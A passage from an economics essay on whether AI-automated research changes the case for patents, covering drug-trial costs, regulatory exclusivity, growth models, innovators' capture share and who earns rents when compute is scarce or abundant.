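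The earlier study of cancer trials, summarised in Budish and colleagues' 2016 review, instead compared cancers that kill quickly with cancers that kill slowly. A cancer trial generally has to show that patients live longer, so it finishes sooner when the disease kills quickly. The evidence suggested that companies would do more research if trials were shorter. Patents may not be the reason, because impatient investors would prefer quick results even if patents never expired. The study is therefore better evidence about what would happen if AI shortened trials than about how patent length affects research.

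P4 also depends on how much patents obstruct later researchers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied this in 2015, using cases from the US appeals court that handles patents. The court assigns judges at random, and some are more willing than others to invalidate a patent, so comparing invalidated patents with upheld ones resembles an experiment. Invalidating a patent increased citations of it by later patents by about 50% on average. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The increase came from small companies building on patents that large companies had owned.

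Only disputed and fairly valuable patents reach that court, and citations are a rough measure of research. The study also can't show how many of the original inventions would have appeared without patents. Still, patents seem to obstruct other researchers most in computing, where AI can often test its own ideas, and least in drugs, where it can't. Automation could make the obstruction worse if many more AI systems try to build on each patent, or milder if those systems are good at finding ways around patents.

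An older survey, reported by the economist Edwin Mansfield in 1986, also found large differences between industries. In it, 100 US companies said how many of their recent inventions they would have developed without patents. Companies making textiles, rubber, vehicles and office equipment said patents had made no difference, while drug companies said they would not have developed most of their inventions without patents.

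### Patents as a reward for development

Even if a machine could invent at no cost, somebody would have to pay to bring the invention to market. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think the need to fund that work is a better argument for patents on AI-made inventions than the need to encourage inventing. A company may not pay to develop an invention that its competitors can use as soon as it succeeds, because it would struggle to make money from something they all have.

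Their main evidence comes from inventions funded by the US government. Before 1980 the government usually kept the patents and would not license them exclusively. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25% to 30% of the patents that the government had let companies own. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities to patent publicly funded inventions and license them exclusively, and both their patenting and their licensing income rose.

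This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies presumably kept the patents they already expected to use, which would explain much of the gap. Licensing income is also a poor measure of use, because an invention that everyone uses freely earns none. The argument doesn't apply to inventions that need no development, because competing companies would adopt them at once. De Rassenfosse and colleagues worry, though, that owners would keep some of these inventions secret. A company that both invents and sells may also earn enough to cover its costs without a patent.

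When ideas are cheap to produce, patents can also add to the cost of development, which they were supposed to help pay for. A patent goes to whoever had the idea, but someone else may have to pay for the trials. If one company uses AI to patent 10,000 molecules and another wants to test one of them, the second company has to buy permission from the first.

### When untested ideas become public

An idea can be hard to develop if nobody owns it. Patent offices refuse applications for inventions that are already public or that would be obvious from what is public. Suppose an AI system publishes a million molecules and suggests a disease that each might treat, and one of the suggestions is right. A company that later picks out this molecule may be unable to patent it because the idea is no longer new. Without a patent, competitors could sell the drug after the company had spent $180 million on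 trials. The company therefore doesn't run the trials, and nobody finds out that the drug works.

Rai (2025) warns in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* that speculative AI ideas could defeat the incentive for careful research in this way. Quinn (2026) also warns, in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery. Under US law, an earlier publication can already defeat a patent even if nobody had recognised its medical importance, as Budish, Durvasula and colleagues explain. In 2025 an appeal board at the US patent office ruled against patents held by Johns Hopkins University because the plan for a clinical trial had been public, even though it contained no results.

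A published list of molecules might not stop a company from patenting one of them, since the publication generally has to include enough detail for a skilled reader to make it. The company might also be able to patent a particular dose or formulation, although competitors can often avoid such narrow patents. Rai proposes stricter rules about which information can block a patent, so that careless speculation would be less likely to do so. She would also ask applicants for better evidence that an invention is useful, which would make it harder to patent 10,000 untested molecules.

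### Protecting the test instead of the idea

Governments can also reward whoever does the testing. Under regulatory exclusivity, a regulator refuses to approve competing copies of a product for some years. The FDA gives five years to a drug with a new active ingredient, and three years to a new use that required new clinical trials. The protection starts at approval, so slow trials don't shorten it. The owner doesn't have to sue to enforce it, and can usually get it even if somebody had already published the idea.

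In the drug example, the existing exclusivity periods are too short to recover the full cost of $182 million. Five years of exclusivity are worth about $88 million and three years about $56 million. Without a patent, the drug would need about twelve years. That length is plausible, because US law already grants it to biological drugs, such as antibodies.

A milder version protects only the trial data. Since 1984, makers of generics in the United States have been able to rely on the original company's trials instead of running their own. Data protection prevents this for a time, but they may still enter the market if they repeat the trials. The advantage is that if AI makes trials cheaper, the barrier to competitors falls along with the cost the first company has to recover. But repeating a trial wastes money, and it may mean giving some patients a placebo when doctors already know the drug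 works. A complete ban on copies avoids this, but it requires a legislature to choose the right number of years.

Neither version would solve the metformin problem. The FDA can stop a generic maker from advertising the new use, but doctors can still prescribe the generic sold for the old use. Budish, Durvasula and colleagues suggest that electronic health records could show what each prescription was for, so the price could depend on the use. Italy has tried something similar with cancer drugs. The drawback is much closer surveillance of patients and doctors.

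Regulatory exclusivity also needs a regulator that controls entry to the market, which medicines have but a new battery material may not. Rai thinks exclusive rights other than patents may eventually have to become the main incentive if the cost of innovation falls dramatically across many fields. These rights would still raise prices while they lasted, so their length would matter for the same reasons as a patent's.

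### Could AI make trials cheaper?

All these calculations hold development costs fixed, but AI may lower them too, for example by making it less expensive to find patients. Software that matches patients to trials may save staff much of the work of reading medical records, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Other parts of a trial are harder to speed up. If a drug is supposed to slow Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait long enough to see whether patients decline.

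AI could save more by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose the $180 million in the example pays for four trial programmes at $45 million each, and one succeeds. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in two, the development cost per successful drug would fall to $90 million.

| What AI changes | Discovery cost | Development cost | Break-even term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $180 million | 13.9 years |
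| Discovery is ten times cheaper | $2 million | $180 million | 12.1 years |
| Trials are also 20% cheaper | $2 million | $144 million | 9.1 years |
| Half of trial programmes succeed instead of a quarter | $2 million | $90 million | 5.2 years |

The last two rows both assume the cheaper discovery from the second row. They show that a fairly modest improvement in trials shortens the break-even term more than a tenfold improvement in discovery does.

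If predictions became good enough to replace drug trials, most of the remaining case for long exclusivity in drugs would disappear, but regulators have good reason to be cautious about relying on predictions. Doctors once widely prescribed hormones to women after menopause to prevent heart disease. Rigorous trials later showed that the treatment increased the risk of heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. An AI system trained on the medical records of the time might well have made the same mistake.

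## Who needs the reward when machines do the research

Somebody has to pay for compute and trials, however capable the machines become. P3 is the claim that too few discoveries would appear if these funders could not expect a return. AI seems to weaken this claim, because machines work without a reward. The UK patent office raised this point in 2019, and *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?*, a paper from the US policy institute American Action Forum, also makes it.

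Most human inventors, like machines, don't receive the profits from patents on their inventions. Scientists who invent something at work usually have to assign the patent rights to their employer, and they earn the same salary whether or not the invention sells. Shuji Nakamura developed the first bright blue LEDs at the Japanese company Nichia in the early 1990s, and Nichia gave him a bonus of 20,000 yen, or about $180. He later had to sue the company to get more, and received roughly $8 million.

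Employees get some of the money from patents. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Patrick Kline and colleagues compared US companies whose first patent applications succeeded with similar companies whose applications failed. About 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus went to workers in higher pay. But most of the reward went to the companies, and the patent had to influence their decision to build a laboratory. Automation doesn't remove the need to influence such decisions, because investors still choose between buying compute for research and putting their money elsewhere, whether or not AI systems could themselves deserve a reward.

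Many scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing their own problems, and some would work on them for nothing. Automation may remove this saving, because the electricity for a data centre costs the same however interesting the problem is. But a curious person who once needed a team may now need only a few hundred dollars' worth of AI, so more discoveries could come from people who never expected to profit.

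### How profit pays for research

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) is the standard account of how profit leads to growth. In the model, researchers invent designs for new machines, and each design comes with a permanent patent. Companies will pay up to the present value of the patent's profits for a design. They hire researchers until the designs one more researcher would produce are worth just that researcher's wage. Other researchers can study every design for free, which makes their work more productive. If patents brought in no profit, nobody in the model would pay for research and growth would stop.

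Romer's inventors keep their markets for ever. In *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt instead assume that each invention is a better version of the last one and takes over its whole market. If the owner earns π a year, the interest rate is r, and a better product arrives at an average rate of h a year, the monopoly is worth:

π/(r + h)

The permanent patent worth $400 million in the earlier example would be worth $133 million if a replacement arrives every ten years on average, and $36 million if one arrives every two years. In this model, expected future research lowers the reward for research today.

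People do the research in both models, so wages determine its cost. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy where machines take over a growing share of research tasks. A country cannot double its number of scientists in a year, but companies can keep adding machines as the economy grows. Growth could then speed up a great deal, unless the tasks machines do badly hold everything else back. If machines did all the research, the price of compute would determine its cost instead of wages.

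### When another unit of compute pays

A company will buy one more unit of compute for research if it expects the resulting discoveries to bring in more than the compute costs. While that is true, existing companies expand and new ones enter. They try the most promising ideas first, so each further unit of compute yields fewer discoveries, and their orders may also push up its price. Research stops expanding when:

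q × s × V = p

Here q is the number of discoveries from one more unit of compute, V is a discovery's value to society, s is the share of that value the owner captures, and p is the price of a unit of compute. Economists call this a free-entry condition because it describes the level at which research settles if anyone can start doing it.

Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million to society, a unit of compute costs $1 million, and each unit yields 0.05 discoveries. A discovery then takes 20 units and costs $20 million, so its owner has to capture 20% of its value to break even. If better AI raises the yield to 0.5 discoveries per unit, the same discovery costs $2 million and the owner has to capture only 2%. A short head start might be enough to capture that much without a patent.

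But 2% is only enough to keep the old amount of research going. If owners still captured 20%, they would receive $20 million for a discovery that cost $2 million. Companies would do more research until the hardest discovery they attempted cost $20 million again.

The earlier pool of ideas illustrates how this affects P3. There, doubling the budget for an idea makes 15% more ideas affordable. Suppose every idea is worth $100 million and a 20% share produces 1,000 discoveries before AI makes all of them ten times cheaper.

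| Owner's share | Discoveries before | Discoveries after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 631 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,585 |
| 100%, so every idea worth its cost goes ahead | 1,380 | 2,187 |

After the fall in costs, a 2% share produces as many discoveries as a 20% share did before, so cutting the reward by 90% would maintain the old pace of discovery. But P3 is about how the discoveries people make compare with the discoveries worth making, and more are now worth making. At a 2% share, companies miss 54% of the worthwhile discoveries both before and after the fall in costs. So in this illustration, AI makes society much better off at any given share but doesn't reduce the proportion of worthwhile discoveries that companies miss.

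The shortfall disappears if no idea originally cost more than $20 million, because a 2% share would now pay for all of them. The bottom row of the table shows how many ideas are worth pursuing. It doesn't justify giving owners 100% of the value, because the table leaves out the harm done by high prices.

### What could raise the required share again

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the productivity of US research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a tenfold gain in productivity would last about 43 years before a discovery again took as much effort as it did at the start. But productivity falls because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If machines went through the remaining ideas ten times as fast and kept up that pace, they could use up the gain in a little over four years. The estimate is based on human research,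 and economists dispute whether a shortage of ideas explains the decline, so the four-year figure is less a forecast than a warning that the gain could be brief.

Compute could also become more expensive as more companies want it for research. If its price rose from $1 million to $10 million a unit, the owner would need 20% again. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, the research group Epoch AI assumes that extra spending increases the supply of AI chips much less readily than the supply of ordinary equipment. A new chip factory takes roughly two years to start production, so a sudden rise in demand would raise prices before it raised output. So far, however, supply has grown quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold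 a year.

In the extreme case, the amount of compute available for research is fixed. Doubling the owners' share would then double what companies bid for compute without producing any more discoveries, and chip owners would get the gain. A larger reward only helps if it draws in chips, electricity or effort that people would otherwise use for something else. This weakens the incentive argument during a chip shortage, when compute prices may absorb much of the money that patents bring in.

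The third risk comes from competitors, who also have better AI. Suppose inventions arrive ten times as often, so a better product appears every year instead of every ten years. At $20 million a year, the monopoly's value falls from $133 million to $19 million, a factor of seven. If each invention also costs a tenth as much, research is still more profitable than before. In the formula above, replacing products ten times as often always cuts the reward by less than tenfold, because the interest rate stays the same. Faster replacement would therefore cancel much of the saving but could not outweigh it by itself. However, a sevenfold fall in the reward would stop development of a drug that still needs $180 million of trials.

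### How much innovators have captured

William Nordhaus, whose trade-off is the basis of the economics of patent length, also made the best-known estimate of the capture share. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he concluded that innovators in US businesses outside farming captured about 2.2% of the value of innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

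Nordhaus looked at how prices and profits move when productivity improves, rather than following individual inventions. If a new process cuts a company's costs by $10 and the company cuts its price by $9, it has kept 10% of the gain. Nordhaus applied this reasoning to figures for the whole sector and estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the yearly benefit, and judged that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up.

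The benefit to society lasts much longer than the owner's profit, so the owner's share of the total depends on how heavily one discounts the future. If the benefit lasts forever, the two figures give a share of about 2.2% at a discount rate of 9% and 1.4% at 5%.

The 2.2% estimate alone can't show how much reward innovators need or how many discoveries society is missing. Some people conclude that innovators don't need much, since innovation flourished for half a century while they kept almost nothing. Others conclude that society must be missing many discoveries, since innovators receive so little of the value they create. But the estimate is an average over all innovation, including gains from public research, imported ideas and factory-floor experience, which nobody had to fund out of patent profits. A drug company could capture far more than 2.2% and still decide against a marginal project.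 The estimate may also be too low for the free-entry condition, which uses income before research costs, because company accounts usually deduct research spending before reporting a profit.

Even with those cautions, the number is useful. A capture share of 2.2% would not have covered the cost of the $20 million discovery in the example, but it would just cover the same discovery at $2 million. If AI cuts costs similarly across many fields, the ordinary rewards of doing business could pay for a lot of research that used to need special protection.

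### Who pays in models of automated research

Recent models of AI and growth tend not to focus on this question. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner, rather than investors, decides how much of the economy's output to spend on chips, hardware research and software research, and tries to maximize the whole population's consumption over time. The capture share is in effect 100%, because the planner counts every benefit no matter who receives it.

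Epoch AI recognises this could substantially overstate how much companies would invest. Users can therefore switch on an "R&D wedge", which makes the planner underestimate what research achieves and so spend less on it. Comparing runs with and without the wedge shows how much a shortage of private incentives could slow AI progress, but Epoch AI lists the wedge's size among the model's highly uncertain inputs. *GATE* also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, so it can't show whether P3 holds for drugs or batteries.

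Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or compute. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. That productivity gain would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is worth roughly one further point.

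Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They took a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, but also that the feedback is getting stronger. As long as the feedback remains below the threshold, fast progress depends on people continuing to put in more money. Even above the threshold, AI research would still require money. *GATE* assumes that about 30% of computing hardware wears out each year, so just keeping the stock constant takes steady investment.

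Money can also create a feedback loop, because higher output finances further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with another, in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In one simple simulation, with software research fully automated but only 5% of work automated in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

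The financial loop continues only if some of the extra output reaches people who want to spend it on research. In the earlier example, with a 20% share and 0.05 discoveries per unit of compute, a discovery brings its owner $20 million, which buys 20 units and pays for one more discovery. At 0.5 discoveries per unit, the same $20 million pays for ten more. If the owner's share then drops to 2%, each discovery again pays for only one more. A discovery could therefore add greatly to national income while leaving its owner unable to finance the next one. Governments could make up the difference from taxes, or outside investors could provide it, but they would have to choose to.

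When Cunningham and colleagues add financial loops to their model, they assume that the stocks of compute and data grow in proportion to output. They acknowledge that this is far from the current situation. AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money instead of revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect to earn later. The companies' revenue is also probably a small share of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, and the answers implied benefits to users well above what the companies were paid.

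This is better evidence for P3 than anything about the motives of machines. Investors are paying for AI research in the hope of very large profits, and some of them would presumably stop if governments ruled those profits out. But those profits would come mostly from selling access to AI models, which companies can protect by keeping the models on their own computers. Patents on what the models discover may matter much less to investors. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at work that customers pay for. Investors would then have financed rapid progress but have little to sell.

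### Too little research, too much, or the wrong kind

In Romer's model, the market always does too little research, because later researchers learn from each design without paying for it. Aghion and Howitt found that the market could also do too much. A new product's profits come partly from the company it replaces, and society gains nothing from that part. Suppose a slightly better battery is worth an extra $5 million to society but lets its maker take $30 million of profit from a rival. A company would spend up to $30 million to develop the battery, although society loses if development costs more than $5 million.

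Cheap research could make such contests more common. Many companies may use similar AI systems and arrive at the same ideas. Only one of them can then get the patent, and the others have wasted their compute. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. That decline is small, and scientists who were already more productive may have adopted AI sooner. Still, the findings suggest that the extra research is not going into a wider range of topics.

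*Bridging Distant Ideas* attributes the shift toward less ambitious projects to competition. Combining very different ideas opens up more follow-up work, which attracts competitors who replace the original product sooner. In the main simulation, automation first leads companies to attempt more ambitious combinations, but this reverses once AI does about 80% of research tasks. With stronger spillovers and easier entry, the reversal comes at about 25%. If ambitious projects did not open up more opportunities for competitors than modest ones, automation would never make companies less ambitious in this model. The result therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has yet tested for automated research.

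Under fairly broad conditions in the model, companies choose less ambitious projects than would be best for society, because they consider the competition a breakthrough will attract but not the benefits of what those competitors invent. The paper suggests that stronger and longer protection may encourage more radical work. In the model, however, a longer patent term would have no effect, because an owner's profits end when a better product arrives, not when the patent expires. Protection would have to be broad enough to hold back the better product, which would reward the first breakthrough by delaying the follow-up inventions that made it so valuable.

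The market can also put the right total amount of money into the wrong fields. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, used patent citations to map which fields build on which others. They found that a planner who cared about long-term growth would move research towards fields at the centre of this network, whose discoveries help many others, though the case for doing so is weaker in a country that gets many of its ideas from abroad. Companies have little reason to make this shift, and Liu and Ma argue, much as Arrow did about basic research, that the gap between the planner's choice and the market's is widest for fundamental technologies. Longer patents would help only a little, because they increase the reward most for inventions that already sell well.

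## Compute owners and the rents from discovery

The case for patents also rests on P2, the premise that people who make discoveries cannot recover the cost unless they can exclude others. But a company can also recover its costs through a head start, secrecy, or owning something that competitors need to sell the same discovery. If scarce compute is something competitors need, companies with a lot of it may not need patents and may also collect much of the value of other people's discoveries.

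### Profiting without a patent

A head start mainly protects products that soon go out of date. Secrecy works when competitors can't work out the invention from the product. A chemical company can keep a manufacturing process secret, but competitors can analyze a pill to identify its molecule.

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to the owner of the complementary assets, who may not be the inventor. Complementary assets are whatever a company needs to turn an invention into sales, such as factories, distributors and repair staff. They must be hard for competitors to buy or build quickly, so an ordinary warehouse that anybody can rent doesn't have this effect.

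The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo blame the cost of staying ahead, since EMI had put all its revenue from the scanner back into further development. Teece put more weight on the training and servicing that hospitals needed, which larger equipment makers such as General Electric could supply and EMI could not.

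The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that a competitor who builds one perfect copy of a BMW is no threat to BMW unless the competitor can build millions at the same cost and offer similar loans, warranties and servicing. Barnett favours strong patents, but he thinks that outside the life sciences, weaker ones change who does the research without greatly reducing private spending on it. Small companies accounted for about 5% of US business research in 1966, when courts were hostile to patents, and almost 24% in 2006, after two decades of stronger protection. Venture capital and the software industry also grew enormously over those forty years, so patents probably explain only part of the rise.

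Companies' behaviour in court fits this pattern. Of 740 companies that signed briefs in US Supreme Court patent cases between 2006 and 2016, only 30% supported the patent owner. Among Fortune 500 companies, the figure was 21%. Venture capital firms supported the patent owner every time.

A small biotech company has no factory or sales force to protect its idea. It has to show the idea to a larger partner, who could then use it without paying, the problem Arrow described. P2 is therefore often false for a large company and true for a small one. Automated research could make this difference more important. Somebody with $100,000 worth of AI might find a better battery material, but without a patent they would struggle to sell it to a company that already owns battery factories.

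Compute is a complementary asset for some discoveries. A better way of training language models is worth most to a company with a hundred thousand chips to run it on, and a rival who reads about the method still needs the chips. The discoverer of a new antibiotic may also have spent a fortune on compute, but a rival who copies the molecule needs a chemical plant and no AI. Spending more on research doesn't prevent copying, and it leaves the discoverer with more to lose. For antibiotics and battery materials, then, compute owners earn money mostly by renting compute to researchers, at a price that depends on what else is scarce.

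### Scarce compute or scarce problems

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, works out who gets paid in each case. He extends a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI attempts problems and solves a share z of them. Each attempt uses one unit of compute and one problem, and both have a price. Competition drives profits to zero, so if r is the price of the compute and p is the price of the right to work on the problem, then when AI works alone:

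p + r = z × the value of a solved problem

The table shows the results if a solved problem is worth $1 million and AI solves 60% of those it attempts.

| | Price of compute per attempt | Price of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than compute | $600,000 | $0 |
| More compute than problems, and AI works alone | $0 | $600,000 |
| More compute than problems, but each needs a person | $0 | $0 |
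| Anyone can create a new problem for $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

With 1,000 problems and enough compute for 900, some problems go unsolved and compute owners can charge the full $600,000. With enough compute for 1,100, some of it sits idle, and its owners undercut each other until the price reaches zero. The price changes this suddenly only because every problem in the example is equally valuable. If problems differed in value, extra compute would go to less and less valuable ones, and its price would fall gradually, though not below the cost of electricity.

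In the third row, workers receive the income. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI systems beat radiologists on some tests by 2017. Radiologists' pay is nevertheless at an all-time high because someone still has to handle unusual cases and take responsibility. Workers could also receive the income from automated research if each experiment needed a technician or a doctor's signature.

In the last row, the $200,000 only covers the cost of creating the problem, so it isn't a rent, and compute owners keep the rest. Garicano calls this a "packaging cost", the cost of turning a messy need into a task with the right data and a way to check the answer. If packaging cost more than $600,000, nobody would create new problems and the price of compute would drop back to zero.

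Testing a hypothesis requires somebody to supply data, a laboratory or patients, and in biology these are often missing. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write that the OpenAI Foundation expects many of the remaining advances against disease to need more observations as well as better models. The foundation is giving more than $125 million to organisations that create or preserve public datasets. If AI research becomes cheap while such data stays private, hospitals and drug companies that hold patient records could charge a great deal for access, though public datasets would leave them with less to charge for.

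A broad patent can also reduce the supply of problems open to researchers, because anyone who wants to improve the patented technology needs the owner's permission. A compute glut could therefore make existing patents more valuable, even as cheaper research weakened the reason for granting them.

### If compute can do all the work

The outcome in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is almost the opposite of Garicano's glut. Restrepo imagines an economy in which enough compute can do any job, including scientific research, and the supply of compute grows without limit. The price of compute still settles at a positive level A, the extra output that one more unit produces, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

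People in this economy earn at most the price of the compute that could replace them. Suppose the compute to replace one worker costs $100,000 a year. If the economy has a million such workers and enough compute to do the work of another million, workers receive half of all income. Once there is enough compute to do the work of 99 million, they receive 1%, although each still earns $100,000.

Restrepo and Garicano disagree because they make different assumptions about whether useful work runs out. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labour always doubles output and that nothing else is scarce, while Garicano assumes a fixed number of problems. Research probably has some fields of each kind. Uncertainty about how many ideas are left affects the rent on compute as well as patent length.

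Restrepo also considers how discoveries raise the productivity of compute. In that version, output is:

Y = Z × A × (compute used in production + labour measured in compute)

Z is the level of technology, which anyone can use. A discovery that raises Z by 1% raises the income from every unit of compute in production by 1%, whether or not its owner contributed to the discovery. Once workers' share of income had become negligible, a company with a fifth of the world's compute would therefore receive nearly a fifth of the benefit without a patent. That is about nine times the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated innovators received in the past. A company with a millionth of the compute would receive a millionth of the benefit, so it would have almost no reason to pay for the research.

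In this model, very concentrated ownership of compute could partly replace patents as an incentive. This applies only to discoveries that make compute more productive across the whole economy. A company that sells computing time, for example, has little to gain from a cure for a rare disease unless it can sell the cure.

Restrepo doesn't ask who would pay for research in a market. He first assumes that a fixed share of compute goes to science and then calculates the share that would be best for everyone:

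λ = g / (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

Here g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, ρ is how much people discount the future, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If compute grows by 20% a year, β is 2, ρ is 2% and γ is 1, about 31% of compute should go to research. Owners who each hold a tiny share and have no patents would put almost none of their compute into research.

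### When a fixed supply stops earning rent

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that even if the world has a fixed number of chips, their owners' ability to earn a rent depends on whether the chips limit output. In the paper's first case, companies combine compute with other resources to meet a fixed demand. As technology improves, they need less of everything to produce the same amount, so an extra chip saves them less. In a simple version where compute and other inputs matter equally, a tenfold improvement in productivity cuts the rent on the same stock of chips by a factor of 100.

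In the second case, buyers want more than the chips can produce, so they bid against each other for the limited output and the rent lasts. In Song's simulations, which use invented numbers, the rent falls from 64 to almost nothing in the first case and rises from 446 to 607 in the second.

Song's model covers goods that people use up and that sell at competitive prices, so it fits computing time better than discoveries. For automated research, the test is whether laboratories would still want more compute after AI had become much more efficient.

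Compute has so far remained scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. It also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), calls compute the scarcest resource in AI in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Revenue was therefore roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster, but the figures would look similar if OpenAI had bought compute to match its sales.

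### Many rival models

Companies that train AI models can make little money even when compute is scarce. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that their profits are limited because customers can switch to another model by changing a setting, while suppliers each dominate their own part of the industry. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. In spring 2026, MiniMax M2.5, then the most widely used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

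That limit may be quite high for research. If a successful project is worth $1 million, a model that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% is worth an extra $50,000, far more than the difference in token prices. Competition from another leading model would hold the price down more than competition from a cheap model that fails more often. A reader who had helped write an earlier proposal for a publicly funded European AI laboratory told Garicano and Saa-Requejo that Chinese open models appeared to be falling further behind.

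In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

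If that is right, the head start is short. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a new capability in its first quarter, then keeps selling the same quantity as the price falls by the average 47% a quarter. It will take in about $213 million in total, about $196 million of it in the first year. Sales usually grow as prices fall, which would spread the income out, but the head start would still be much closer to a one-year patent than a twenty-year one.

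Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work. AI companies have also used investors' money to sell below cost, but these subsidies can't explain much of the trend. Prices fell 13-fold every year for several years, and selling at a tenth of cost would account for only a single tenfold fall.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This may help those companies retain customers, but they won't necessarily keep the savings. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 in August. Prices for the most capable models have held up better, perhaps because customers with difficult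 work will pay for small improvements.

AI prices can fall without reducing chip owners' rents. If a chip can answer 1,000 questions an hour at one cent each, its owner earns $10 an hour. If better software lets it answer 13,000 questions an hour and the price falls 13-fold, the owner still earns $10 an hour. This would explain why OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt barely moved during one of the fastest price declines on record. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, the rental price of even Nvidia's older chips was rising in spring 2026.

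They expect much of the money to go to Nvidia, the three large makers of memory chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced processors. AI chips took 9% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2025, and their share is forecast to reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Established customers have multi-year contracts that a newcomer couldn't quickly match. Teece described this kind of control over a complementary asset, and it would still exist if the chip designs had no patents.

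In their account, companies that know how to use AI also win. They think the obstacles to using it are mostly workflow, authority and private data, which a slightly better model does little to remove. In drug research, this would favour companies that already run trials.

AI companies could keep more of the value if their models improved by being used, much as more searches once helped Google give better results than Microsoft. But business customers usually forbid AI companies to train on their data. A drug company's failed experiments might be very useful for training a better scientific model, so the company has good reason not to share them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge that coding may be different, and that self-improving AI would be the extreme case.

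### What $3 trillion has to earn back

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years on data centres, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that haven't started and run for up to 30 years. The total also includes some unrelated spending, such as Meta's consumer devices and payments for content.

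Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion of commitments that don't yet appear on the balance sheets of seven companies, and about $770 billion of debts and leases that do, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two counts include some of the same companies, so adding them would count a lot of the spending twice.

These figures show how much the companies need to earn, but are little guide to how much rent they will collect. Suppose a $100 billion data centre consists of $60 billion of chips that last five years and $40 billion of buildings and power equipment that last thirty. To return 10%, it has to bring in about $20 billion a year above its running costs. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that it would earn nothing, they would need to expect $30 billion a year from it if it succeeded. All of that $30 billion would be quasi-rent, though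 an outsider who saw only the successful data centre might call a third or more of it rent.

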